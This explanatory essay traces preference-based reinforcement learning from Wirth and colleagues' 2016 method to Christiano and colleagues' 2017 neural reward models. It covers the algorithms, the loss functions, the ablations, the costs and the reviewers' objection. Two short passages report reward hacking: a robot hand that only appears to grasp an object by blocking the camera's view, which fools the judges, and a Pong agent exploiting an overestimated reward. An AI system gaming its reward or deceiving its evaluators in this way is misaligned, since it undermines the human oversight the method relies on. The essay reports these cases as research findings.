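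Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann test two ways of turning the samples into a reward. One uses only the most likely sample, and the other averages all of them. Averaging is simple because the score is linear in the weights, so a state's average score is its score under the average weights.

One task had 700 weights and 41 answers, so the weights can change in at least 659 independent directions without affecting any answer. In the Bayesian fit, the average weights in those directions stay at the prior's value of zero. The method therefore cannot recover the true reward from so few answers, but as Wirth and colleagues note in the survey, it is enough to find a reward with the same best policy.

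### Improving the policy in small steps

Once the reward weights are set, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. To solve it, Wirth and colleagues developed actor-critic relative entropy policy search (AC-REPS), which extends a method from 2010.

It first estimates a Q-function, Q(s, a), the total score to expect after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. This is another weighted sum of features. For every recorded step from s to a next state s′, the algorithm computes the reward under the new weights and draws a fresh action a′ from the current policy. It then looks for the Q-function that best satisfies

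Q(s, a) = w · φ(s) + γ Q(s′, a′)

across all the recorded steps. The technique, least-squares temporal difference learning, only requires solving a system of linear equations.

When a new answer changes the weights, the algorithm rescores all its old steps and reuses them. Forty passes of the swing-up task below could produce 24,000 recorded steps, compared with 41 answers. Most other model-free methods in the survey by Wirth and colleagues could not reuse their experience, so they needed many more runs.

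Next comes the change to the policy. If the agent simply switched to the action with the highest Q-value in each state, its ten new runs would be nearly identical and the judge would have little to compare. AC-REPS instead maximises the average Q-value under a limit, ε, on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old policies. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. The solution is

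new(a | s) ∝ old(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η)

V(s) is a baseline for each state. It comes from an extra condition that the average state features stay the same, because the agent can choose its actions but not the states it is in. The algorithm calculates η from ε.

Suppose the agent has two actions in a state and currently takes each half the time. A limit of ε = 0.1 allows it to take the better action 72% of the time, ε = 0.3 allows 87% and ε = 0.5 allows 95%. These figures are the same whether the Q-values differ by 1 or by 100, because η adjusts to the scale. This helps because the fitted scores have no natural unit, and an exploration method with a fixed temperature would behave differently every time a new fit changed their scale.

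The solution only covers actions that the agent has tried in states it has visited. To extend it to other states, Wirth and colleagues fit a Gaussian process policy, giving more weight to the recorded actions with larger exponentials. For any state, the Gaussian process predicts an average action and a spread, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. The number of parameters grows with the data, so the form of the policy doesn't have to be chosen in advance. However, even a simplified version of the Gaussian process took up most of the computing time.

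### Which trajectories the judge sees

The algorithm asks the judge to compare the best trajectory so far with the one of the ten new trajectories that has the highest predicted score. The winner becomes the new best. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, this rule tends to show it to the judge quickly. The rule does not select comparisons for having uncertain outcomes, and it does not use the uncertainty estimates from the Bayesian fit.

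On the first pass there is no reward model, so the algorithm selects two random pairs to query. Wirth and colleagues didn't tune the number of questions, because each tuning run would have meant more work for a human expert. But they did tune ε, the steepness m and the width of the prior by hand on the preference tasks. Doing the same with a human judge would require extra answers that the reported totals don't include.

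### Four simulated tasks

A program answered every query from the task's true reward. The sizes of the tasks were as follows:

| Task | State | Features | Steps per run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | One of 25 squares | 25 | 300 | 25 |
| Bicycle balancing | 4 numbers | 400 | 50 | 25 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 2 numbers | 700 | 60 | 40 |
| Acrobot | 4 numbers | 300 | 500 | 15 |

In the gridworld, the true reward doubles from square to square, from 1/256 in one corner to 1 in the opposite corner, and a chosen move succeeds only half the time. Finding a good route is easy once the rewards are known, but it is hard to work them out from comparisons of runs that collect similar totals. Wirth and colleagues used a simple table for the policy so that they could compare their method directly with the 2014 method of Akrour and co-authors, and theirs did better. The linear program also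 did better than the Bayesian fit. Wirth and colleagues suggest that solving an approximate problem exactly can work better than using sampling to roughly solve the right one.

On the bicycle task, the linear program and the average of the Bayesian samples performed almost equally well, and both did better than the most likely sample. This was a short test of balance. Wirth's dissertation, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses a simulated step of a hundredth of a second. If the 2016 experiment used the same step, each run lasted half a second.

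In the harder swing-up task, the pendulum starts hanging down and the motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth first. Early policies never reach the upper positions, so the judge's first answers contain no information about those positions. All three fits stalled for a while at a return of about −1,900. The linear program reached this level first, but the most likely Bayesian sample was the quickest to get past it, and the average of the samples did worst.

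The acrobot is a robot with two links and a motor only at the joint between them. It has to swing its tip above a line, and it loses one point per step. After 15 passes, the median return of the linear program was −211.3, or about 211 steps to the goal. Wirth and Fürnkranz's earlier method, every-visit preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), reached −385.2 in the same setting.

Wirth says that part of this large gap probably comes from the Gaussian process policy rather than the new reward model. EPMC uses a table instead, with 10,000 cells for the acrobot. The acrobot result also rests on 10 trials, half as many as for the other tasks, and Wirth and colleagues had time to try only the linear program.

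A random policy rarely reaches the goal within 500 steps, and a judge who sees two failures has no preference between them. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann therefore helped the learner by making sure that every trial produced a preference within the first three passes, which the user of a real robot couldn't count on.

No fitting method was best on all four tasks, but the linear program did reasonably well on each and took far less computing time. A commercial solver finished it in under 0.1 seconds, while the Bayesian sampler took 80 to 90 seconds in the gridworld and 100 to 150 seconds in the other tasks. For the later version in his dissertation, Wirth reports 1 to 30 minutes per pass, including the Gaussian process. At that speed, 40 answers would take between 40 minutes and 20 hours, and the judge would spend nearly all of that time waiting.

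### Does exploration need a plan?

In their broadest conclusion, Wirth and colleagues suggest that directed exploration might be unnecessary, provided the agent doesn't become greedy too fast. The methods of Akrour and colleagues use directed exploration, calculating which new behaviour would be most worth showing to the judge. Wirth and colleagues base their suggestion on AC-REPS doing better than the earlier methods with undirected exploration, which only adds random variation to the policy's actions and slowly reduces it.

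The 2016 experiments can't show whether exploration made the difference, because the methods they compare also differ in how they fit the reward and optimise the policy. The dissertation contains better evidence, because Wirth changed one part of the algorithm at a time and ran 30 trials for each setting.

Wirth compared four rules for choosing queries. These were the 2016 rule, the expected utility of selection from Akrour and colleagues, and versions of two rules from Wilson and colleagues, query by disagreement and expected belief change. On the bicycle, the choice of rule made no difference, and five answers were usually enough. In the gridworld, expected belief change and the expected utility of selection were clearly better. On the swing-up, only the two rules from Wilson and colleagues got past the plateau quickly. The 2016 rule had trouble converging in both the gridworld and the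 swing-up. Wirth recommends expected belief change, because choosing queries only for improvement neglects exploration.

He also tried a bonus for states whose score was still uncertain. In the gridworld, the bonus sped up learning and helped the agent avoid settling on a suboptimal policy. It made little difference on the swing-up. Random exploration of the environment therefore worked fairly well in these small tasks, but the choice of which questions to ask the judge mattered more than the 2016 paper implied.

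The limit ε had little effect on results for the bicycle or the acrobot. On the swing-up, results improved as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.2, but were clearly worse at 0.4.

Another problem is that the reward keeps changing. When a new answer alters the weights, an old policy that was worse than the current one may become the best available, which doesn't happen in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is fixed. The 2016 algorithm always continues from its current policy. In the dissertation, Wirth instead restarts each improvement from whichever past policy scores highest under the new weights. On average, this took the algorithm back 2.6 to 4.4 passes in the gridworld, depending on ε, and 0.5 to 1.1 passes on the swing-up.

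### What was new in 2016

Wirth and colleagues describe their method as learning continuous, non-parametric policies from a small number of preferences. In his dissertation, Wirth writes that, to his knowledge, all other available algorithms needed a model of the environment, a policy with a fixed list of parameters, or both. The table of requirements in the survey by Wirth and colleagues supports this claim, since the 2016 method is the first for which it lists no requirements.

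The method also has requirements that the table doesn't cover. It still needs features, and it assumes that all trajectories start in the same state. Wirth and colleagues suggest handling several starting states by adding an artificial one that leads to each of them at random. This meets the formal assumption, but a judge may still prefer a run because it happened to start in a better state.

Most of the method's parts had precedents. The linear program came from inverse reinforcement learning, and the policy step came from earlier work on relative entropy. Akrour and co-authors had already used a linear reward for each step and a probability distribution over its weights in 2014. The new parts were the mixed likelihood and a version of relative entropy policy search that works from Q-values. Combining the parts was the larger advance. Because the reward model scores single steps, the agent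 can learn from every step it has taken, including those in runs the judge never saw. Earlier methods had to give up this advantage or depend on experience collected in advance.

### Errors, people and images

These experiments used a simulated judge, not a human, and it made no mistakes. Wirth and colleagues left noisy preferences to future work.

Wirth took up that question in the dissertation. He dropped the step function from the likelihood and kept only the sigmoid, which is the Bradley-Terry model when m = 1. He then added random noise to the reward in the swing-up task before computing the judge's answers. The algorithm converged even at the highest noise level, but it needed substantially more answers.

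A second test, on the bicycle, used the noise model of Akrour and co-authors, in which the judge errs more often when two runs are similar. The new method beat theirs in the median trial but had trouble converging in the worst quarter of its trials. Wirth suspects that undirected exploration was the cause. Random variation around a single policy produces similar runs, which the judge is most likely to rank wrongly.

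Wirth's only data from people came from chess, where he compared preferences drawn from expert annotations with those given by a chess program's hand-written evaluation function. When the experts had marked one position as winning for White and the other as winning for Black, the two sources agreed 83% of the time. For positions with neighbouring marks, agreement fell as low as 61%. After Wirth removed the preferences that disagreed with the program, the learner recovered the hand-written function from only a tenth of the remaining data. This is partly circular, because he had kept only preferences that fit that function, but it does show that the data contained enough information and that contradictory answers were holding the learner back. The same filtering isn't possible when a robot's user gives 40 answers and a quarter of them are wrong, because there is no such program to check them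 against.

The tasks were also small. States in the continuous tasks consisted of two or four numbers, such as angles and speeds, and Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann did not test the method on camera images. Radial basis functions only work if nearby states have similar values. By pixel distance, two pictures of a thin pendulum a few degrees apart can be as different as pictures of opposite positions, because they may have no rod pixels in common.

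Wirth saw the features as the next obstacle. He wrote that linear functions are too restrictive without expert knowledge, and that kernels need many basis functions, which increases the number of preferences required. He named deep neural networks as one alternative but saw a difficulty in fitting them, because the fitting procedure would have to include the sum over steps. A run's features can be added up before they are weighted only if the model is linear.

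## 2017: neural reward models on MuJoCo and Atari

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained neural networks using the sum over steps that Wirth had expected to cause trouble. Their program runs a network on every step of the two clips in a query, adds up the outputs for each clip, and adjusts the network so that the preferred clip gets the higher total. They tested this on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on Atari video games, where the agent receives only the screen image.

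### Three processes at the same time

In Wirth's method, the judge had to wait between passes. The 2017 system avoids this by splitting the usual loop into three processes that run at the same time. One trains the policy, one cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to the judge, and one fits the reward model to the judge's answers. Each process uses the latest data it has instead of waiting for the others, so a judge can answer every few seconds while the agent practises much faster than real time.

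The drawback is that the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which had already worked with changing rewards. These methods make actions that led to higher scores slightly more likely. For the robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy, much as the 2016 method did. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), with 16 copies of the game running in parallel.

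*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* kept the usual settings for both algorithms except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. It adjusted this bonus because TRPO relies on its small steps to keep the agent exploring, and that may not be enough when the reward changes.

### What the judge sees

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) for the robots and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) for Atari. The judge could choose either clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The system stored each preference or tie as a number μ, which was 1 if the judge preferred the first clip, 0 if the judge preferred the second and 0.5 for a tie. It discarded the pair if the judge couldn't tell.

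Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were told to pick the clip in which better things happen, and were given a line or two about the task. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were to judge first by movement to the right and use height to decide close calls. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

The two clips in a query almost never started from the same state, although most earlier methods had required them to. Under the Atari instructions, judges therefore had to consider only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including whether it had more lives left.

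Christiano and colleagues also ran every task with a simulated judge, which added up the true rewards in each clip and always chose the clip with the higher total. Points are rare in some Atari games, so both clips often scored zero and the result was a tie. Ties never made up a large majority of the answers, and the reward model could still learn from them that the two clips should have similar totals.

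### The reward networks

For the robots, the reward model is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It takes the current observation and action and returns one number.

The Atari network takes the last four frames of the game, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 input numbers. Four convolutional layers, each with 16 pattern detectors, detect local patterns such as edges and shapes. A layer of 64 units combines the results, and a final unit outputs the score. By a conservative count, the network has about 64,000 adjustable weights, compared with 700 in the largest reward model of 2016. The system has to fit the network's weights to a few thousand answers.

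### From clip totals to a loss

Write R₁ and R₂ for the undiscounted sums of the network's scores over the two clips. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that the judge prefers the first clip:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

The loss for one answer is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the answer:

L = −μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P)

If the totals are 3 and 2, then P = 0.731. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picks the first clip, 1.31 if the judge picks the second and 0.81 for a tie. Training minimises the sum of these losses over all the answers.

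Christiano and colleagues then changed the formula to allow for careless judges. They assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. The predicted probability becomes

0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5

which is 0.708 in this example instead of 0.731. It can never rise above 0.95 or fall below 0.05. The plain Bradley-Terry model treats a mistake as nearly impossible once the difference between the totals is large, but a person can press the wrong key on any query.

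### The gradient for linear and deep models

To reduce the loss, the training algorithm needs to know how the loss changes with each weight. Let Δ = R₁ − R₂ be the lead of the first clip. The derivative of P with respect to Δ is P(1 − P), so with the plain formula

dL/dΔ = −μ(1 − P) + (1 − μ)P = P − μ

This is the predicted probability minus the actual answer. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to any set of weights is (P − μ) times the gradient of Δ.

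For a linear model, Δ = w · (ψ₁ − ψ₂), where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the feature totals of the two clips. Its gradient is the difference between those totals:

∇L = (P − μ)(ψ₁ − ψ₂)

For a network with weights θ and per-step score r, the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∇L = (P − μ)(Σₜ ∇r(step t of clip 1) − Σₜ ∇r(step t of clip 2))

The linear formula is a special case of the neural network one, because the gradient of w · φ with respect to w is φ. But φ stays the same throughout training, while ∇r changes with every weight update. A program can therefore add up a linear model's features once, before fitting starts, but with the Atari network it has to process all 50 steps of a query again each time it uses the answer. Standard neural network software computes these gradients automatically, so Wirth's difficulty adds computing time but doesn't require a new algorithm.

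The delivery robot shows the difference. The judge prefers A, with three parcels and one closed door, to B, with one parcel and two closed doors. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each run as a single step. The linear model starts with a weight of 1 for parcels and 0 for doors. The network has one hidden unit, which computes h = max(0, u₁ × parcels + u₂ × doors), and its score is v × h. With u = (1, 0) and v = 1, it gives both runs the same scores as the linear model. Both models then take one gradient step of size 1:

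| | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of A before the step | 2 | 2 |
| P | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Gradient of the lead before the step | (2, −1) | (2, −1) for u, 2 for v |
| New weights | w = (1.24, −0.12) | u = (1.24, −0.12), v = 1.24 |
| Lead of A after the step | 2.60 | 3.21 |
| Gradient of the lead after the step | (2, −1) | (2.48, −1.24) for u, 2.60 for v |

The linear model will keep using (2, −1) for this pair however long it trains. In the network, the hidden unit began by counting parcels, but the judge's answer has changed it so that it now also subtracts about a tenth of a parcel for each closed door. The next answer will change v according to this altered feature, and will change u by an amount that depends on the new v.

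The 10% allowance changes the gradient too, though this is easy to miss. Matthew Rahtz, in the code repository *learning from human preferences*, published an independent reproduction of the method and left the allowance out, because he couldn't see a way to implement it that would affect the gradients. Mixing the probabilities as above does affect them. The table gives the size of dL/dΔ, which is how strongly one answer pulls on the model:

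| Lead of the clip that the judge preferred | Pull, plain formula | Pull with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.250 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.606 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.439 |
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.043 |

With the plain formula, the answers that contradict the model most have the largest effect on the fit, so a few accidental wrong answers can distort it. With the allowance for error, an answer to which the model assigns a very low probability has almost no effect. The risk is that a correct answer will also have almost no effect when the model is badly wrong.

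### Keeping the network from memorising the answers

A network with tens of thousands of weights could memorize a few thousand answers and score new clips badly. Christiano and colleagues took several precautions against this.

The system trains three networks instead of one. If there are 1,000 answers, each network gets its own random draw of 1,000 from them, with repeats allowed, which misses about 37% of the answers on average. The system holds out the same share of the data for each network to test its predictions on answers it hasn't trained on.

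The system adjusts the strength of a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, to keep the loss on these held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the ratio is higher, the network is probably memorising its training answers, and if it is lower, the penalty is probably too strict. In Atari, the system also switches off a random half of the units at each training step, a technique called dropout, so that the network can't rely on any single unit.

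The system rescales each of the three networks' outputs separately, then averages them to get the final reward. Since only differences between scores affect the fit, the system can shift the average reward to zero. It also sets the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, which let the researchers keep the learning settings that already worked with the games' real scores.

### Which clips to show, and when

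To choose queries, the system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs. Each of the three networks predicts the judge's answer for every pair, and the system keeps the pairs on which their predictions vary most.

Suppose three networks each estimate the probability that a person will prefer the first clip in a pair. For one pair they give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and for another they all give 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the networks disagree about the task only in the first, where the person's answer will show which of them is wrong. For the second pair, they agree that neither clip is clearly better, so the answer would probably be random. Christiano and colleagues call this rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to calculate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour and colleagues did in 2012, but left that to future work.

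The system asks many questions early and fewer later, a schedule they call label annealing. For the robots, a quarter of the answers concern clips from an untrained policy, and the rate of queries then falls in proportion to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. After 2 million frames the rate is half what it was at the start. Atari runs begin with 500 answers about an untrained policy and 200 passes of training over them, so that the agent doesn't learn bad habits from a reward model that knows nothing. The rate halves after 5 million frames and reaches a tenth after 45 million.

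The Atari reward model also trains only on the latest 3,000 answers, so in a run with 5,500 answers, the first 2,500 are no longer used by the end. This gives more weight to recent behaviour, which matters because a skilled agent reaches situations it never encountered early in training.

### Removing hints about the goal

Standard test environments can reveal the task even when the agent never receives the reward. Many end a run when the robot falls over. If the reward model happened to score every step positively, the agent would learn to stay upright to keep accumulating score, without any contribution from the judge's answers.

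Christiano and colleagues removed these endings. When a robot falls, the episode continues, and the true reward includes a penalty that the agent has to learn about from the answers. In Atari the agent gets no signal when it loses a life or a game ends, so it experiences one continuous game. They also covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

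"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" removed the penalty for large torques from the original robot tasks' rewards. Nobody can see torque in a video, so this made the tasks easier to judge.

### Results on the robots

The eight robot tasks included running, hopping, swimming, reaching for a target and balancing a pole on a cart. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all of them, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, it did slightly better.

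Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On the four-legged Ant, they were more useful than simulated ones. Judges had instructions to prefer robots that stood upright, and this preference guided learning better than the original reward's bonus for staying upright.

Contractors judged six of the eight robot tasks, and one of the researchers judged the other two, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. Christiano and colleagues note that the true reward in each task was at most a quadratic function of the input features, so a simpler reward model would have been enough if they had cared only about these tasks. The robot results therefore show that the whole system works, but not that it needed a deep reward model.

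### Results on Atari

For the seven Atari games, people answered 5,500 queries per game. The results were more mixed:

| Game | Simulated judge, compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close in the end, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders | Never matched it, but often passed the first level |
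| Breakout | Never matched it; scored 20, or 50 with enough answers |
| Enduro | Hard to learn either way |

The paper is inconsistent about how many simulated answers these runs used. One sentence gives 350, 700 or 1,400, which are the numbers for the robots and may have been copied by mistake. The discussion of the results mentions 3,300, and the later tests of individual components used 5,500. The larger numbers fit the rest of the text better, because Christiano and colleagues report that human answers often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones, and 3,300 is 40% fewer than 5,500.

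They offer three possible reasons for that gap: people made mistakes, contractors judged the same run by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven hours. A burst of answers covers only what the agent was doing at the time.

With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. That seems harsher than the paper, which reports substantial improvement on Breakout, but the paper's Breakout scores of 20 and 50 come from the simulated judge.

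In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, training on human judgments produced a better driver than training the same algorithm on the true score. The resulting agent performed about as well as DQN, an earlier deep reinforcement learning method. Agents score in Enduro by overtaking, which random driving rarely achieves, so an agent trained on the true score has little to learn from. Human judges favoured any progress towards overtaking.

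### One run for each human result

Every curve for human feedback comes from a single training run, while the curves for the simulated judge are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. This matters because random differences in starting weights and early exploration can decide whether a deep reinforcement learning run succeeds.

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes testing his own version of the method. His simplest test was to move a dot to the middle of a square. After it worked once, he ran it three more times with the same settings, and only one of those runs succeeded. The failure on Qbert and part of the success on Enduro may therefore have been due to chance. The human results are most convincing where results from many tasks agree, as on the robots. They can't support fine comparisons between human and simulated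 answers on a single game.

### Behaviours without a reward function

Christiano and colleagues then trained three behaviours for which the environments had no reward:

- The Hopper robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, from 900 queries in less than an hour.
- The two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 queries in under an hour.
- The Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames of play. Changes in the background confused it.

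The researchers judged these clips themselves, so the experiments don't show that an outsider could have taught the same tricks. The results are videos, with no score.

According to the paper, it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for such behaviours, but OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes one for the backflip. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that rises with the robot's height and two other quantities. OpenAI took two hours to write this reward and found the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. The comparisons therefore saved about half the time and gave a better result, judging by two animations that OpenAI made and assessed itself.

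OpenAI also described a failure that more judgments of the same kind would not have fixed. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object moved its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it, and the judges rewarded this. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

### How much it cost

The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per query on average, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor. Training took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which cost about $700 a month. Answering 5,000 queries took roughly 5 hours, which they valued at the US minimum wage.

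Christiano et al. concluded that further savings in human time would soon stop being worthwhile, because computing already cost nearly as much as labour. Their cost estimate covers one successful run with known settings. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months to get a simpler version of their method working.

Published figures differ on how much of the agent's behaviour the judges had to watch. The paper gives less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, while the abstract on the conference's website and Leike and colleagues give about 0.1%. The settings in the paper support the figure of less than 1%. On Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video, about 1% of the roughly 70 hours that OpenAI says the robot practised.

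### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time to find out what each contributed. In these tests, a simulated judge gave 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

In the ablation without online queries, all the human answers came from the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that no answer had covered. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. This was reward exploitation, which Leike and colleagues trace to overestimated rewards in those unfamiliar situations. It was the clearest result of the ablations. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns.

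**Single frames.** On the robot tasks, the researchers also tried replacing the clips with single steps. Performance differed greatly, and they estimated that single steps would need significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They couldn't run this test on Atari because the reward model there needs four consecutive frames. Clip length also affected how quickly human judges could answer. With very short clips, they spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, answer time grew in proportion to clip length. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame, so the researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth began.

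In another experiment, the simulated judge gave the true total reward of each clip instead of comparing two clips, and the network learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a score contains more information than a choice between two clips. This is probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, the rewards had been clipped so that in effect only their sign mattered. The two kinds of feedback still gave clearly different results from game to game, but neither was consistently better. The test probably makes scores look more useful than they would be with human judges, because people found it hard to score clips consistently, while a simulated judge does so perfectly.

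Choosing pairs at random instead of by disagreement did not consistently hurt performance, and on some tasks the disagreement rule made it worse. Rahtz found the same in early experiments and switched to random queries. He suggests that the rule may pick too many strange clips and too few ordinary ones, or that three networks may give a poor measure of uncertainty.

The version without an ensemble had only one network, so it could not choose queries by measuring disagreement between networks and chose them at random instead. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the random-query version than with the full system. Christiano and colleagues plot the results but draw no conclusion from them. Rahtz also used a single network and still trained an agent to play Pong with a simulated judge and to stay level with other cars in Enduro with a human judge.

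The "no regularisation" version kept dropout but removed the penalty on large weights. The paper again gives the curves without discussing them. Rahtz's agents managed without this penalty and also without label annealing, since he asked for answers at a constant rate. His Enduro task was easier than the original because he limited the length of the race to keep the weather from changing.

In Rahtz's experiment with Enduro, the judge gave enough answers to cover nearly every position a car can have on the track, so it is unclear whether the network generalised from them or memorised which positions were good. He suggested testing a much simpler model that finds the most similar clip already judged and uses its rank as the reward.

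None of these ablations removed the 10% error allowance, which would have been hard to test with a simulated judge that never makes mistakes. They didn't remove the rescaling of the rewards either, though it may matter. Rahtz reports that training failed for a couple of months because of faults in how his program normalised rewards and pixels, while the reward model's accuracy in predicting the judge's answers looked fine throughout.

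## 2017: the reviewers' objection, tested part by part

Christiano and colleagues presented their method in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. NIPS published the comments of the paper's three unnamed reviewers. One recommended the paper, but the other two thought the method added little to earlier work.

### The three reviews

Reviewer 1 wanted NIPS to accept the paper because the problem was important and the experiments were well conducted, and expected it to get a lot of attention. The reviewer also noted that it had little theory and no guarantees, and asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The reviewer suspected that preferences sometimes worked better than the true reward because people might judge behaviour by something like value, the total reward expected from a state onwards, and not only by the reward within a clip.

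In three sentences, Reviewer 2 described the work as a trivial extension of existing systems to problems with many more dimensions, done "without any major difficulties". The reviewer named no earlier paper and didn't discuss the results.

Reviewer 3 found the paper interesting, clear and technically sound, but "rather incremental", and cited "Wirth '16", the method of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, as an example of earlier work that was too similar. The reviewer added that using a neural network for the policy and moving to MuJoCo and Atari would be unimpressive as the main algorithmic contribution. This description leaves out the neural network that predicts the reward. Akrour and co-authors had already used a neural policy in 2014, but neural reward models were new in this area.

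The published comments do not include scores, an author reply or a committee summary, so it is unclear how much weight the objection had in NIPS's decision to accept the paper.

### What the authors claimed

Christiano and colleagues didn't claim a new kind of algorithm. They write that their basic approach is the one Akrour and co-authors used in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows that of Wilson and colleagues. They stress the difference in scale. The earlier continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, while theirs had dozens, and their Atari agents used no hand-designed features. They say they needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and co-authors but less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

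They also place their work in a recent trend toward using large neural networks for reward learning, citing examples from inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Using a large network to learn rewards was therefore not new in machine learning as a whole.

The paper cites the 2016 method only once, in a list of ten earlier works on learning from ratings or rankings, and never explains how the two methods differ.

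### The two methods side by side

In the table below, a part counts as inherited if an earlier preference-based method or ordinary reinforcement learning already had it in much the same form. A part is adapted if Christiano and colleagues substantially changed an existing one, and new if no earlier method in the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues had it.

| Part | 2016 method | 2017 method | Mark |
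|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Fit, improve, run and ask, in turn | The same steps, all running at once | Inherited |
| Preference likelihood | Step function mixed with a sigmoid | Sigmoid mixed with 10% random answers | Adapted |
| Reward features | A table, or bumps centred on visited states | Learned from the answers | New |
| Fitting | Linear program or sampling | Gradient descent | Adapted |
| Uncertainty | Samples of the weights | Three networks | Adapted |
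| Policy optimiser | AC-REPS, developed for the paper | TRPO and A2C, both existing methods | Inherited |
| Query rule | Best run so far against the most promising new run | Pairs on which the networks disagree most | Adapted |
| Unit compared | Whole run | Clip of one to two seconds | Inherited |
| Start states | Same for both runs | Usually different | New |
| Judge | A program | People or a program | Inherited |
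| Preferences per task | 16 to 41 | Mostly 700 to 5,500 | Adapted |
| Task size | Up to 4 numbers per state | Up to 28,224 pixel values | New |

The best evidence for Reviewer 3's objection is the survey's own classification. Wirth and colleagues sort the algorithms by several design choices, and the 2016 and 2017 methods have the same entries for nearly all of them. Both learn a reward from preferences between trajectories, explore through random variation in the policy, and ask for new preferences after each round of policy improvement. They are also the only two methods listed with no special requirements. Their entries differ only in the algorithms that fit the reward and optimise the policy.

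The 2017 preference likelihood is also close to the one Wirth and colleagues used in 2016, which already had a sigmoid as one of its two parts. The other part differs, which matters mainly for answers that strongly contradict the model. If there are four answers and the preferred run trails by 10 points, the 2016 formula gives a loss of 11.4, and this loss keeps growing as the gap widens. The 2017 formula allows for 10% random answers, so its loss can never exceed 3.0. One bad mistake by the judge can therefore dominate the fit in the 2016 method but not in the 2017 method. This change is useful for human judges, but small.

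The use of short clips came from Wilson and colleagues, who had also asked the judge about cases where two candidate policies disagreed. Christiano and colleagues instead chose queries on which their reward networks disagreed, and they credit work from 2014 for a similar approximation of uncertainty. This change doesn't add much to their case for novelty, because choosing queries by disagreement gave no consistent benefit in their own tests.

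Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann developed a new policy optimisation algorithm for the 2016 paper, while Christiano and colleagues used two existing ones and adjusted one setting. The survey describes TRPO as comparable to the family of methods behind AC-REPS.

Human judges weren't new either, since Kupcsik and co-authors had already had people judge a robot's handovers. Wirth and Fürnkranz had already learned from a large number of preferences, using 2.12 million from annotated chess games. The new part was how little of the agent's behaviour a judge had to see. In the 2016 swing-up task, the judge saw at most 43 of the agent's 400 runs, or 11%. In the 2017 experiments, judges saw less than 1% of the agent's experience.

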